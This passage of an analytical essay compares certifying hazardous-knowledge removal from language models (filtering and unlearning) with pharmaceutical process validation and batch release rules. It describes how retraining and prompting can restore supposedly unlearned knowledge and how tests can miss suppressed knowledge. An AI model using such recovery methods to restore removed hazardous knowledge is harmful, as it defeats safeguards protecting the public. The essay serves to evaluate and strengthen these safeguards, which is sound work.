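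When the researchers inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not remember them. A developer that planted its invented facts early could therefore mistake ordinary forgetting for removal by the pipeline. To avoid this, the developer needs to plant facts throughout training and measure any natural loss in the untreated model, much as virologists check how much virus dies in storage. The model also remembered a text better when it appeared more often, and less well when the researchers increased the amount of other text from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens. A developer should probably plant facts at several frequencies and report a log reduction for each.

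Wei and colleagues also tried three unlearning methods on their largest model: RMU, representation rerouting and SatImp. They used each method to try to remove half of the texts that had appeared 256 times and keep the other half. The goal was a model that did no better on the removed half than one never trained on it, and that lost nothing else. No method achieved this, and all three damaged the model's knowledge of the texts it should have kept. A planted-knowledge study should therefore include facts to keep as well as facts to remove.

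In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) controlled where a model stored planted knowledge. They divided 1,200 profiles of invented people into six groups. Training on each group could change only that group's own 5 per cent of weights, chosen at random from most of the model's weights. The researchers could then check whether an unlearning method altered the weights that held the information. Leading methods did well when judged by the model's answers, but they changed many of the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the information back. A simple method directed at the right weights removed the information much more robustly.

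This suggests that one reason unlearning fails is that it changes the wrong weights, although a developer would not know the right weights for knowledge that the model picked up naturally. The test set is also small for certification. It has 100 profiles to forget for each type of information, such as phone numbers, and the model knew all of them beforehand. If the model recalled none afterwards, that would support a claim of about 1.5 logs. Writing thousands of invented facts, and varied documents that contain them, is a lot of work, but language models can do much of it, as they did for the dataset in *FictionalQA* (2025).

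### Planted facts may be too easy to remove

The spores in a steriliser test have to be harder to kill than the microbes on the product. If they were easier to kill, their death would be little evidence that the product was sterile. Planted facts may well be easier to remove than the knowledge they stand in for, since most of the methods that Deeb and Roger tested removed invented birth years more thoroughly than facts from original training.

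In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in models that take both pictures and text. They applied the same unlearning method, with the same settings, to real faces and landmarks that the models knew from their original training and to invented ones that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. Knowledge of the invented faces and landmarks collapsed during the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly.

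The researchers' explanation is that original training ties a fact to much other useful knowledge, while fine-tuning adds fairly isolated facts. So an unlearning method can in principle remove fine-tuned facts by undoing the fine-tuning, without damaging anything else. Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical assumptions, removing a fact learned in original training must damage some of the knowledge tied to it.

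A developer can reduce this problem by planting the facts during the original training, as Wei and colleagues did, and by repeating them often in different words. It could also connect them to real knowledge, for instance by giving the invented fungi real host plants and a plausible chemistry. But the connections that make a fact harder to remove also make it easier to guess, and the facts would no longer be independent. The more realistic test would therefore support a smaller claim.

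Measured removal also depends on the form of the question. In the experiments by Chew and colleagues, RMU lowered one model's score on questions with pictures from 75 to 5 per cent, but its score on similar questions in plain text fell only from 80 to 74. These scores correspond to a reduction of about 1.2 logs on the picture questions and almost none on the text questions. A developer should ask about each planted fact in several ways and use the lowest reduction measured.

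Skills are harder to handle because a model that can diagnose a failed experiment does not hold that ability as a list of items that can be counted before and after removal. A developer could plant an invented language or the rules of an invented laboratory procedure, then test the model on new problems. The developer could report how much further training the model needed to recover the skill, but a "3-log" reduction in a skill would have no clear meaning.

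Some evidence suggests that results for facts do not carry over to other behaviour. *RepSelect* (2026) compares removing biological knowledge with removing a harmful tendency, tested using material on animal abuse. Existing methods seemed to remove the tendency well, but a single pass of retraining almost completely restored it. A log reduction measured on catalogue numbers should not support a claim about what a model is willing or able to do.

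### Whether a small model can stand in for a large one

Virologists must show that their small-scale equipment performs like the factory's. A developer who tested the pipeline on a small model would need similar evidence that the results apply to the full-size model, and research so far gives no simple rule for scaling them up.

Larger models learn more from the same data. The 8-billion-weight models in the *Hubble* experiments memorised planted texts after fewer repetitions than the smaller models did. A large model might therefore learn a fact that appeared only a few times, even if a small model would not. Unlearning can shrink this difference. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that larger models had memorised more beforehand but ended up with forgetting scores similar to those of smaller models. This is encouraging, but the models had learned the material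 by fine-tuning, and the scores compare their answers with the original text without testing whether retraining would recover it.

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how much knowledge clever prompts could recover after unlearning. For facts about Harry Potter, the prompts recovered less from larger models, and the correlations between size and recovery were −0.92 and −0.96 for two unlearning methods. For facts about politicians, one of those methods showed almost no correlation (−0.12). The effect of size seems to depend on the subject, so a developer could not safely measure the trend on invented fungi and apply it to virology.

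Settings that work at one model size may also fail at another. Chew and colleagues compared two unlearning methods, RMU and KL Min, on a single model. RMU was clearly better at one learning rate, but KL Min was far better when they raised the rate fivefold. Developers often change the learning rate when they train a larger model, so a log reduction measured on a small model might not apply to a larger one, even if both used the same unlearning method.

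Unlike a drug company, which would not add a virus to a batch intended for patients, a developer could run the test on the real product, because invented facts about fungi are harmless. In the *Hubble* experiments, the planted material made up at most 0.08 per cent of the training text, and the researchers found no loss of general ability. A commercial developer could plant facts in its main training run, let a random half of them bypass the filter, and save a copy of the weights before unlearning. Comparing the two halves in that copy would measure the effect of the filter, and comparing the copy with the finished model would measure the effect of unlearning. The developer would not have to train a second large model, and it could run the recovery training on copies of the weights.

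The people who tune the pipeline must not know which facts are planted. If they did, they could remove those facts thoroughly and leave the hazardous knowledge in place. An outside certifier could write the facts and keep the list, though someone would still have to add the documents containing them to the training data without showing them to the rest of the team.

### Steps that share a weakness

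Suppose a filter removes 99 per cent of the planted facts and unlearning removes 99 per cent of the facts it receives. Each step achieves 2 logs. If the steps work independently, the total is 4 logs and 1 fact in 10,000 survives. But if 0.5 per cent of the facts are in a form that neither step can remove, at least 50 in 10,000 survive and the total cannot exceed 2.3 logs.

Removal pipelines seem prone to this problem because a developer is likely to use the same list of topics and search terms for the filter and the forget set. Both the filter and the unlearning would then miss a document in a language the list doesn't cover. Two lists from separate teams might help, but the teams would probably overlook some of the same things.

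Successive unlearning methods could also fail together. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) divided the internal activity of models into components and found that most of the change caused by unlearning occurred in a few dominant ones. Retraining tended to restore those components first. The pattern held when the researchers used only a quarter of the forget set. If two methods both rely mainly on the dominant components, the same short retraining might undo both, and adding their log reductions would be wrong.

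A developer can check this directly by measuring each step with its own planted facts, then running another set of facts through the whole pipeline and comparing the total reduction with the sum of the separate reductions. If the filter and the unlearning each gave 2 logs but the whole pipeline gave only 2.5, the certificate should use 2.5. Virologists can seldom check a large sum this way, because they would have to start with an enormous amount of virus to detect any at the end. A developer with 10,000 facts has a similar difficulty above about 3.5 logs, so a larger claim would still depend on an argument that the steps work differently from each other.

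### From a log reduction to what remains

The developer would finish the calculation as a drug company does, by multiplying the amount of hazardous knowledge in the untreated model by the fraction that survives. If the model knew 5,000 hazardous facts and the pipeline achieved 3 logs, about 5 would remain. But the 5,000 would be a guess, because nobody has a way to count such facts.

Facts left in a model also pose a different kind of risk from virus left in a medicine. If a medicine contains one virus particle per million doses, nearly every patient receives none. But five facts left in a model are in every copy, and anyone who finds a way to extract them can use all five. A three-log (thousandfold) reduction might therefore be far too little if one of the five was critical.

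The planted facts could help show which kinds of knowledge survive. The developer knows how often each fact appeared, in what language and in what type of document, so it can check what the surviving facts have in common. If most of them came from tables, for example, the filter probably handles tables badly, and the developer should look for hazardous tables in the real training data before relying on the log reduction.

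## Validating a process that makes only one model

A log reduction measured in one run of a removal pipeline applies to the next run only if the two runs behave alike. Drug companies check this by repeating the process. For FDA, the goal of validating any manufacturing process is evidence that it "is reproducible and will consistently deliver quality products". A developer who trains a single large model has the equivalent of one batch. Even if that batch is good, it shows only that the process can work, not how much the results vary from run to run.

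### The custom of three batches

In the traditional approach to validation, a company makes several batches under routine conditions and checks that the results agree. Under the European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), the version now in force, the company must choose and justify a number of batches large enough to show the normal range of variation and any trends. At least three consecutive batches are generally acceptable, and requiring them to be consecutive prevents a company from making ten and presenting the best three. A company can argue for a different number if, for example, it uses standard methods or already makes similar products at the site, and it may have to add data from later batches. The batches should normally be the same size as those it will sell.

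US regulations set no minimum number of validation batches. According to *Recent Statement by FDA on Process Validation*, FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations* states that a company does not need three successful validation batches before release. FDA accepts that the idea of requiring three is widespread, but considers a fixed number too simple as proof of validity. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) likewise holds that a company may need fewer or more than three, depending on how well it understands the process. ISPE acknowledges that specialists still disagree about which statistical methods to use to set the number.

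### What three successes prove

Suppose every batch has the same probability p of failing, and one batch's failure does not affect the next. The chance of n good batches in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three batches, the bound is 63 per cent. A process that spoiled 63 per cent of its batches would still produce three good ones in a row about one time in 20, so three successes alone cannot rule out a failure rate that high.

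| Runs with no failures | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Quality Magazine uses the same formula to choose sample sizes, and gets 59 samples for 95 per cent confidence that a process is 95 per cent reliable. Few drug companies could afford to make 59 full-scale batches before selling anything. Even 90 per cent reliability would take about 30 runs, which would be neither practical nor cost-effective, according to Bioprocess Online's *How To Establish The Number Of Runs Required For Process Validation*.

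### Why three can be enough for a drug

Counting only passes and failures throws away most of what the laboratory measured. Suppose three batches of the 500 mg tablets average 499, 500 and 501 mg, against limits of 475 and 525 mg. The standard deviation is 1 mg. With three measurements, a range of 12.9 standard deviations either side of the average (a figure from standard statistical tables) will cover at least 99 per cent of all batches, with 95 per cent confidence. That range is about 487 to 513 mg, well inside the limits. The calculation assumes that batch averages follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and that the process does not change.

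Drug companies usually have good reasons for such assumptions before they make the first full-scale batch. FDA wants them to use all relevant data from designed experiments and from laboratory, pilot and commercial batches. If the design data are good enough, a company does not usually have to explore the whole operating range at full scale, and credible experience with similar products also helps. The three batches then confirm what the earlier data predicted. FDA describes their purpose modestly, as showing that the full-scale process "appears to make acceptable product". After validation, the company continues the heavier sampling until it has enough data to estimate the variation properly.

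Removal pipelines are much less well understood than tablet manufacturing. An engineer can explain why a tablet pressed too hard dissolves slowly and can predict roughly what a little more force will do. Nobody can predict from theory how much knowledge an unlearning method will leave in a particular model. Three successful runs would therefore be most of the evidence, and the 63 per cent bound would summarise that evidence more fairly than it does for tablets. Although FDA does not generally expect a company to push its process until it fails, a developer of a removal pipeline probably should, because there is no other way to find its limits.

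### What counts as a batch of a language model

A batch corresponds most naturally to one training run and the unlearning that follows it. The units in the batch are the copies of the finished weights, and because these copies are identical, testing one is enough.

But a million identical copies of a model are still only one result. Testing a second copy is like testing the same tablet twice. Repeated tests do not reduce uncertainty about the process, though they do reduce measurement error, for example when a model's answers vary or when a recovery attack works only with certain settings. If evaluators try 59 times to recover knowledge from one model and never succeed, they cannot conclude that the pipeline fails at most 5 per cent of the time, because they have seen only one run, for which the upper bound on the failure rate is 95 per cent.

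The FDA wants enough samples to give statistical confidence both within a batch and between batches. A developer can easily test one model many times, but a single training run can't show how much results vary from one run to the next.

Altering the file also ends the guarantee that copies are identical. Developers often round the weights to fewer digits so that a model costs less to run, or fine-tune it for a customer. A certifier would have to retest each altered version or treat the alteration as another step in the process that needs its own validation.

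The developer can directly test the one model it will release, but those tests can miss suppressed knowledge. The certifier therefore has to rely on evidence from other runs, such as experiments on small models. How far that evidence applies depends on how much the runs differ.

### Differences between training runs

Training runs on the same data differ mainly in their starting weights and the order of the documents, both of which programmers control with a number called the seed.

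In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data, changing only the seed. Each model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But when the researchers swapped the subject and object, to check that the models did not infer "the lawyer visited the doctor" from "the doctor visited the lawyer", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

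BERT is small and old, and the experiment did not involve removing knowledge, so the size of the difference is not a reliable guide to modern models. The experiment still shows that runs with matching scores on a routine test can differ widely in a property the test does not measure, and suppressed knowledge is such a property.

A developer could measure this variation by running the whole pipeline on a small model with, say, ten different seeds and applying the same recovery test to each resulting model. Large differences between the ten would cast doubt on the full-scale model, but small differences would be only moderately reassuring, because a large model might vary more.

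### Predicting a large model from small ones

Developers can predict some results of large models very well from small ones. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported forecasting GPT-4's final prediction error from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power, and its success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most one thousandth. But earlier models had done worse as they grew on a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. GPT-4 reversed that trend and did well.

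Average error over a vast body of text is easiest to forecast because it smooths out thousands of separate abilities. The certifier wants to forecast one narrow ability after an intervention meant to remove it, which is closer to the hindsight task. Small-scale studies of planted knowledge have the same limitation.

Drug companies can avoid testing every version of a product by using what Annex 15 calls bracketing. A company that sells tablets of 100, 250 and 500 mg may validate only the weakest and strongest and infer that the 250 mg tablet is also sound, if it knows the process well enough. A developer could likewise validate knowledge removal on models with 1 billion and 10 billion weights to cover one with 5 billion. But the model that most needs a certificate is usually the largest the developer has trained, so it lies outside the bracket and the developer would have to extrapolate from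 smaller models.

The developer could at least test the extrapolation once. Before the main run, it could use the small models to forecast the large model's score after a fixed amount of recovery training, and write the forecast into the protocol. Suppose the forecast is 30 to 34 per cent and the model scores 41 per cent. Even if the specification allows scores up to 45 per cent, the result would show that the developer does not understand the process as well as it claimed, and someone should investigate before release. A correct forecast would be evidence that it does understand the process, though a single success could be luck.

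### Repeating the steps that are cheap

Some steps of a pipeline cost far more to repeat than others. Training a leading model can cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so no developer is likely to do it three times just to get a certificate, let alone 59. Filtering uses only a small fraction of the computing power that training does, so a developer can run the filter on many collections of labelled text and learn how its error rate varies. But the developer cannot repeat the full-scale training through which a model gains knowledge from the documents the filter missed.

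Repeating unlearning also takes fairly little computing power. If one run takes 0.1 per cent of the computing power used in training, 59 runs with different seeds and on different checkpoints would add about 6 per cent, plus the computing power needed for the recovery tests. If all 59 results passed, the developer might seem to have met the 5 per cent bound.

However, the checkpoints come from one training run, so they share starting weights and much of their training data. If that run stored the hazardous knowledge in a form that the method cannot reach, all 59 attempts could share the weakness and the tests could miss it every time. The 5 per cent bound would apply to the unlearning step as used on that run, not to the whole pipeline. Early checkpoints also tend to contain less knowledge, which makes it easier to remove, so the developer should choose late ones. Older models put through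 exactly the same unlearning method would be more independent evidence.

Measured values help here, as they do with tablets. Suppose three repetitions of unlearning give scores of 26, 27 and 28 per cent after recovery training. With three measurements and an upper limit only, the usual tables show that the limit must be 7.7 standard deviations above the mean to give 95 per cent confidence that 95 per cent of runs will fall below it. The standard deviation here is 1 percentage point, so the limit is 27 + 7.7, or nearly 35 per cent. Three runs could support a limit of 35 per cent but not one of 28, even though all three met it. The calculation would be wrong if unlearning usually worked well but occasionally failed completely, because three ordinary results would not reveal the rare failure.

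Annex 15 allows continuous process verification, in which the company monitors the process closely as it runs, as an alternative to the traditional approach. A developer could similarly get more evidence from a single run by testing checkpoints throughout training to see whether hazardous knowledge starts to appear. But drug companies may use this alternative only if development work has already established that their controls give a high degree of assurance of product quality, and they still have to justify how many batches they use.

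### Selling a batch before validation is complete

GMP makes exceptions for medicines that companies cannot produce several times in advance. One is concurrent release, in which a company sells a validation batch before it has finished the validation study. FDA expects this to be rare, and gives as examples medicines for rare diseases, which may need only an occasional batch, and medically necessary drugs in short supply. The European Commission allows a similar practice, concurrent validation, in exceptional circumstances where the benefit to the patient strongly outweighs the risk. EMA plans to clarify what it expects from companies that use concurrent validation when it revises Annex 15.

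The exception removes the requirement to finish the study first, but most other requirements still apply. Each batch must still comply with GMP, the marketing authorisation and the release criteria in the protocol. In the EU, the Qualified Person must have the results and conclusions before certifying the batch. FDA also wants the company to monitor the distributed batch carefully, assess complaints quickly and act if the rest of the study goes badly.

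Concurrent release assumes that patients need the medicine now, that tests can show this batch is good, that more batches will follow to complete the study, and that the company will hear about problems in time to correct them. A removal pipeline meets these assumptions poorly. Delaying a model may disappoint customers, but it would harm few people the way going without treatment harms a patient. The release tests are only proxies. The next model will probably come from a changed pipeline, so the study may never be complete. Someone who used a model to make a weapon would not report it to the developer. The developer could recall a model that runs only on its own servers more effectively than any drug company can recall a medicine, but it could not recall published weights.

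Short-lived radiopharmaceuticals are another of FDA's examples. Hospitals use fluorine-18, a radioactive form of fluorine, in scans that locate tumours. Half of it decays in about 110 minutes, so nothing useful would remain after a 14-day sterility test. Hospitals therefore inject the product before that result is available. This is tolerable because the same site makes the same product repeatedly, so a good record accumulates quickly, and each small batch reaches few patients. Model weights don't decay, so a developer who waits for test results loses time and revenue but not the product. One release may also reach millions of people.

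### Medicines made for one patient

Some cancer treatments come closer to a batch of one. In CAR-T therapy, staff take immune cells from a patient's blood, genetically alter them to attack the cancer, grow them and return them to the same patient. Each patient's cells are a separate batch that nobody can reproduce exactly. PIC/S's *Guide to Good Manufacturing Practice for Medicinal Products* (2023) has an annex on therapies of this type.

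The manufacturer cannot use up a sick person's cells on validation runs. The EU's GMP guideline for advanced therapies therefore lets it use substitute material, such as cells from healthy volunteers, if it assesses how well the substitute represents patients' cells. The approach assumes that one process can handle the normal variation between donors, and that tests on each batch can show whether the cells are alive, are the right type and do what they should.

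Unlearning could meet the first assumption. A developer could run one fixed method on many different models, using public models as the equivalent of healthy donors, and learn how often it fails. The whole pipeline could not meet it, because every large training run is new. The tests would also be weaker than those for cells. A bad batch of CAR-T cells harms one seriously ill person who has accepted the risk, whereas a bad model release could harm people who never used the model.

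American regulators are moving towards judging a family of one-off medicines together. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing medicine designed for his mutation. That November, two senior FDA officials, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, outlined a "plausible mechanism pathway" for such products in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If a manufacturer succeeds with several patients in a row, each given a bespoke therapy, the FDA could move towards authorising the product for sale. Success with one patient then counts as evidence for the next, because only the part of the design that finds the mutation changes.

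A removal pipeline would resemble this if it stayed the same from model to model while the list of topics changed. But the pathway also depends on knowing the biological cause of the disease, confirming that the treatment hit its target and seeing the patient improve. Nobody knows exactly which weights hold a piece of hazardous knowledge, and knowledge removal has no equivalent of a patient's recovery to show that it worked.

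Since July 2025, UK regulations on modular and point-of-care manufacture have allowed a company to make a medicine in many small units or at the bedside, for instance because the product expires too soon to travel. A central control site holds the licence and supervises the other locations. The scheme depends on every location running essentially the same process, and on the control site being able to tell if one does not. A similar scheme would suit a developer that used one method to remove knowledge from hundreds of customers' fine-tuned models, but it would not help a developer with a single model, because the evidence still comes from repeating the process.

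### An audit that needs many models

The audit of unlearning algorithms by Sarmasarkar and colleagues gives an idea of how many trained models are needed to test a formal guarantee. The guarantee, certified unlearning, sets a limit ε on how far the unlearned model may differ from one never trained on the data. The researchers looked for evidence that the true ε was larger than claimed.

The researchers set aside some records and divided them into groups. In each run, they chose half of the groups at random, trained a model on those groups and the retained data, and then used the algorithm to unlearn the chosen groups. They never trained the model on the other half. An auditor then examined only the finished model and guessed which groups had been in the training data. If unlearning had worked perfectly, the auditor could do no better than chance.

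The researchers trained and unlearned 50 further models as practice for the auditor, to learn how a model's confidence about a record differs between the two cases. Ten more runs served as the test, so auditing one ordinary method took 60 models. Methods with a formal guarantee add noise that hides the differences, so for these the researchers used only six groups and studied all 20 ways of choosing three. With 50 practice models for each choice and 100 test runs, the total came to about 1,100 models.

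The arithmetic for six groups shows why one model is not enough. If the guarantee holds with δ at zero, the chance of identifying the right choice among the 20 is at most

e^(2ε) ÷ (e^(2ε) + 19)

The factor of 2 in 2ε appears because the guarantee compares each unlearned model with a retrained one, and two unlearned models can differ from the retrained model in opposite directions. If ε is zero, the auditor's chance of being right is 1 in 20. An auditor who is right in all of n runs can be 95 per cent confident that the true chance is at least 0.05^(1/n), which is the drug company's formula rearranged. Ten correct runs out of ten give a lower bound of 74 per cent, which means that 2ε is at least 4.0. A single correct run gives a lower bound of 5 per cent, the same as guessing, so it is no evidence against the algorithm.

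The methods without a guarantee did badly on a small image classifier. The table gives the lower bound on ε for three of them. Even a bound of 10 would make a guarantee nearly worthless. For the image test, the records to forget were chosen at random.

| Method | Pictures | Shakespeare text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retained data | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 0.17 |
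| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 4.2 |

After gradient ascent, the network correctly classified 59 per cent of the pictures it was meant to forget, compared with 54 per cent of new ones. Someone who looked only at accuracy might have thought the removal was nearly complete. The same type of method seemed to leave almost no trace of the removed data when used on text, so a good result on one kind of data does not validate the method for another.

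The Hessian-based update, which uses the curvature of the error to calculate the change in the weights, comes with a mathematical proof, but the proof assumes a convex loss, which a neural network does not have. Relying on the proof for a neural network is similar to running a drug process outside its validated range. The bound fell from 142.5 to 10 when the forgotten pictures came from largely different categories than the retained ones. Hazardous biology overlaps with biology that a developer wants to keep, so it is probably closer to the harder case, where the bound was 142.5.

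Two methods whose proofs do cover neural networks, model clipping and rewind-to-delete, passed with very low bounds. Rewind-to-delete returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains on the retained data alone and adds noise. Its proof requires a slow form of training, and the network it started from recognised only about 4 per cent of the pictures, so it had little to forget. For model clipping, the bound was about zero even when the claimed ε was 100,000, which is too large to offer any protection. By the formula above, even 100 perfect guesses among 20 choices would have given a bound of at most about 3.2. A pass in this audit therefore means only that the auditor found no violation, and it cannot confirm the guarantee. On one simpler convex problem, where Sarmasarkar and colleagues expected a tighter audit, two kinds of auditor gave lower bounds of only 1.2 and 2.5 for a certified ε of 10.

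The many runs also did not measure the variation between seeds. The researchers used the same starting weights and data order in every run because they assumed an auditor who knew both. The guarantee has to hold for every starting point, so one failure refutes it, but a pass shows only that it held for the starting point they used.

Auditors of differential privacy have needed only one training run because they plant many records in it and make guesses about all of them together. Sarmasarkar and colleagues borrowed the idea, but unlearning gave a weaker signal for each record, so they pooled several runs. With thousands of planted records, one test run could in principle give a useful bound, but the auditor would still need the practice models.

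A developer with one large model could not repeat its training 60 times, but could repeat a short piece of it. In each of 60 runs, the developer could start from the same checkpoint, fine-tune the model on a different random half of a set of invented records, and then unlearn that half. A bad result would be a strong reason to reject the unlearning method, but a good result would be weaker evidence in its favor, because facts added by fine-tuning tend to be easier to remove than facts learned in the original training.

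## Deciding release from process records and test results

A certifier judging one model has a record of how the developer ran the removal pipeline and a set of test results. The decision is fairly easy when both are good or both are bad. It is harder when the record shows a fault but the model passes its tests. GMP has two rules for this situation that seem to contradict each other.

### Two rules for a faulty batch that passes its tests

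Suppose an operator dries the powder for a batch of tablets for 50 minutes, when the marketing authorisation allows at most 40, and the finished tablets pass every release test. Section 3 of the European Commission's Annex 16 lets the Qualified Person consider certifying this batch. The deviation must have been unexpected, so the rule does not cover planned ones. The batch must also meet its registered specifications, and a risk assessment must conclude that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. For biological medicines, the assessment must take into account that any departure from the approved process can have unexpected effects.

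Suppose a steriliser heats bottles of fluid for injection for 9 minutes, when the validated minimum is 12. The company has permission for parametric release, so it normally releases batches on the steriliser's records alone. To save this batch, the managers order a sterility test, and the samples pass. Under the European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018), a failure to meet the parametric-release specification "cannot be overruled" by a passed sterility test, so the company still cannot release the bottles.

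Both rules will probably remain in force for some time. Neary's (2026) *General Regulatory Update* for Ireland's medicines regulator lists the GMP texts under revision and includes neither annex.

### Releasing a batch without testing the finished product

Parametric release is one form of real-time release testing, in which a company uses measurements made during manufacture instead of tests on the finished product. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Real Time Release Testing* (2012) gives the example of a tablet's drug content, which a company could infer from the weight of the tablets, the evenness of the powder blend, and the purity and particle size of the drug. The regulator must approve this in advance, and the company must understand how the measurements relate to the test they replace. Where applicable, the company takes the measurements and runs the test on commercial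 batches, then compares the results.

The specification still applies to an attribute that is not tested. The certificate of analysis lists that attribute as "Complies if tested", so a batch would not comply if someone tested it and found contamination. A failed test can therefore be grounds for rejecting a batch with good records, although passing a test cannot make up for bad records.

The agency treats a missing measurement differently from a bad one, such as a 9-minute cycle, which is evidence that something went wrong. If a sensor breaks, the company has less evidence, but it may temporarily test the finished product instead, provided its approved application included a contingency plan for this.

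### Whether the test would have found the defect

The two rules can be reconciled as written. The deviation rule applies only to a batch that meets its registered specifications, and a company with parametric release has accepted limits on the sterilisation cycle as its standard for sterility. The bottles miss those limits, so the deviation rule does not apply to them.

This does not explain why regulators want such different results. The best explanation is that a passing test can justify release despite a process fault only if the test would have detected the defect that the fault might cause. Neither annex states this principle, but the European Commission comes close when it says the sterility test can find only major failures. Health Canada's *Annex 1 to the Good manufacturing practices guide* likewise rules out using a sterility test to assure the sterility of a product that has failed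 to meet its design, procedural or validation parameters.

Suppose each of the two faults has a 50 per cent chance of spoiling a batch. Drying the powder for too long would affect all the tablets in much the same way, so testing a few should reveal the problem. Out of 200 batches dried for too long, about 100 would be spoiled. If the tests catch 99 per cent of spoiled batches, 1 spoiled batch will pass along with the 100 sound ones, so a batch that passes has about a 1 per cent chance of being spoiled.

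The short sterilisation might leave 1 bottle in 1,000 contaminated, which a 20-bottle sterility test would detect only 2 per cent of the time. If 100 of 200 batches were contaminated at this rate, all 100 sound batches and about 98 of the contaminated ones would pass. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a batch is contaminated only from 50 per cent to 49.5 per cent.

The principle does not explain why a company using real-time release for tablets also cannot fall back on finished-product tests after a bad result, since a laboratory can measure the content of a tablet very well. The reason may be that measurements during production usually cover far more tablets than the final sample does. The ban also stops a company from running two kinds of test and relying on whichever one the batch passed.

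### Why the stricter rule suits knowledge removal

Suppose a developer's filter crashes and 2 million unchecked documents enter the training data. The developer finishes training and applies an unlearning method, and the model then scores 26 per cent on a biology exam with four options per question, which is close to chance. The model might have scored the same if it had learned something dangerous from those documents and the unlearning had only suppressed it, and even a recovery test might not find that knowledge.

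A passed test therefore provides little information about the fault in the filter, and the certifier should normally refuse to certify the model, as with the bottles. The caution about biological medicines also supports refusal, because the effects of a change in a removal pipeline are similarly hard to predict.

Parametric release lets a drug manufacturer skip the sterility test when the process record is good, but a model developer would still have to run the tests. The European Commission allows parametric release only for products sterilised in their final container by steam, dry heat or radiation, and only if the manufacturer has a history of acceptable compliance with GMP. Real-time release in general requires process measurements that accurately predict the attributes of the finished product. Engineers can calculate the expected number of surviving microbes from the temperature and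 time of a sterilisation cycle, but there is no comparable way to calculate how much virology knowledge a model retains from the number of unlearning updates. The certifier would therefore need both a sound record and a passed test, and a failure in either should normally prevent release.

### The case for the more lenient rule

A critic could reply that the certifier can test the finished weights directly, without the sampling problem that makes the sterility test weak. Evaluators could also attack the model for months if the developer were willing to wait.

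The critic could also question the process limits. A minimum sterilisation time comes from a measured kill rate, but a protocol might require 1,000 unlearning updates only because the developer tried that number first. Stopping after 990 would then be a deviation, but it would be hard to defend rejecting an expensive model over it.

A strict rule could even make the records worse. If any departure from the protocol could lead to the model being rejected, developers would have a reason to set very wide limits or to record as little as possible.

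These are good reasons not to reject a model for every deviation, but passing an exam is still not good evidence about the effects of a failed filter. A reasonable compromise would be to start from the strict rule and allow exceptions for particular faults that the developer has shown the tests can detect.

To justify an exception, the developer could train small models with a deliberate fault, for example by turning off the filter for a tenth of the data, and train clean models for comparison. Evaluators would then test all the models without knowing which were which. If the tests caught all of 59 models that had kept the knowledge, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that the tests catch at least 95 per cent of such models of that size.

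The timing of the test also matters. For medicines made from living cells, the European Medicines Agency may let a company measure an impurity before a purification step, instead of in the final product, if the company has shown how well that step removes it. A developer could similarly give the biology exam to a copy of the model saved before unlearning. That copy would not yet have been trained to suppress its answers, so it would be more likely to reveal knowledge from the unchecked documents. A low score would be some reason to excuse the fault in the filter. But the copy may be poor at answering all kinds of questions, so the evaluators should compare it with an unfiltered model at the same stage.

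### The release decision in each case

A process record is sound if it shows that the developer followed the approved protocol, and faulty if it shows a departure. The table compares the two GMP rules with the proposed rule for a language model.

| Process record | Test result | Ordinary tablets | Sterile product under parametric release | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Passed | Certify | Certify, even without a sterility test | Release |
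| Sound | Failed | Do not certify | Do not certify | Do not release |
| Faulty | Passed | QP may certify if the effect is negligible | Do not certify | Do not release, unless an exception agreed in advance covers the fault |
| Faulty | Failed | Do not certify | Do not certify | Do not release |

A missing record should count as faulty unless the protocol named a substitute in advance. For instance, if the filter's log is lost but the developer has kept the final dataset, the protocol might allow the certifier to rerun the filter and compare the results.

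The exception for a faulty record should also require the certifier to judge the effect of the fault before seeing the test results. Someone who already knows that an expensive model has passed will find it easier to call a deviation negligible.

A developer who argues that a failed test was a false alarm will sometimes be right. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports an example with TOFU, a widely used set of facts about invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned models on questions about some authors and tested them on questions about others. Learning about one author should not help with another, but accuracy rose significantly, apparently because the questions contain accidental patterns. A model that had lost the facts could therefore still fail a recovery test of this kind.

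The certifier should still refuse to release a model that fails a test in the protocol. If developers could dismiss a test after seeing the result, they would tend to find faults only in the tests their models had failed. They should raise any objections while the certifier is choosing the tests.

### How much a passed test adds to the process evidence

Call a model defective if it still holds knowledge that the pipeline was meant to remove. Let p be the share of models from the process that are defective and s the share of defective models that the test catches, and assume for now that sound models always pass. The chance that a passing model is defective is then

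p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the share of all models that are defective but pass, and the denominator is the share of all models that pass.

Suppose 5 per cent of models are defective and the test catches 90 per cent of those. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are defective and the test catches 45. The other 5 pass, as do all 950 sound models, so the chance that a passing model is defective is 5 in 955, or about 0.5 per cent. If 63 per cent of models are defective and the test catches 50 per cent of those, 315 defective models and 370 sound ones pass, and the chance is 315 in 685, or 46 per cent.

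| Share of defects the test catches (s) | Chance of a defect after a pass, p = 5% | Chance of a defect after a pass, p = 63% |
|---|---|---|
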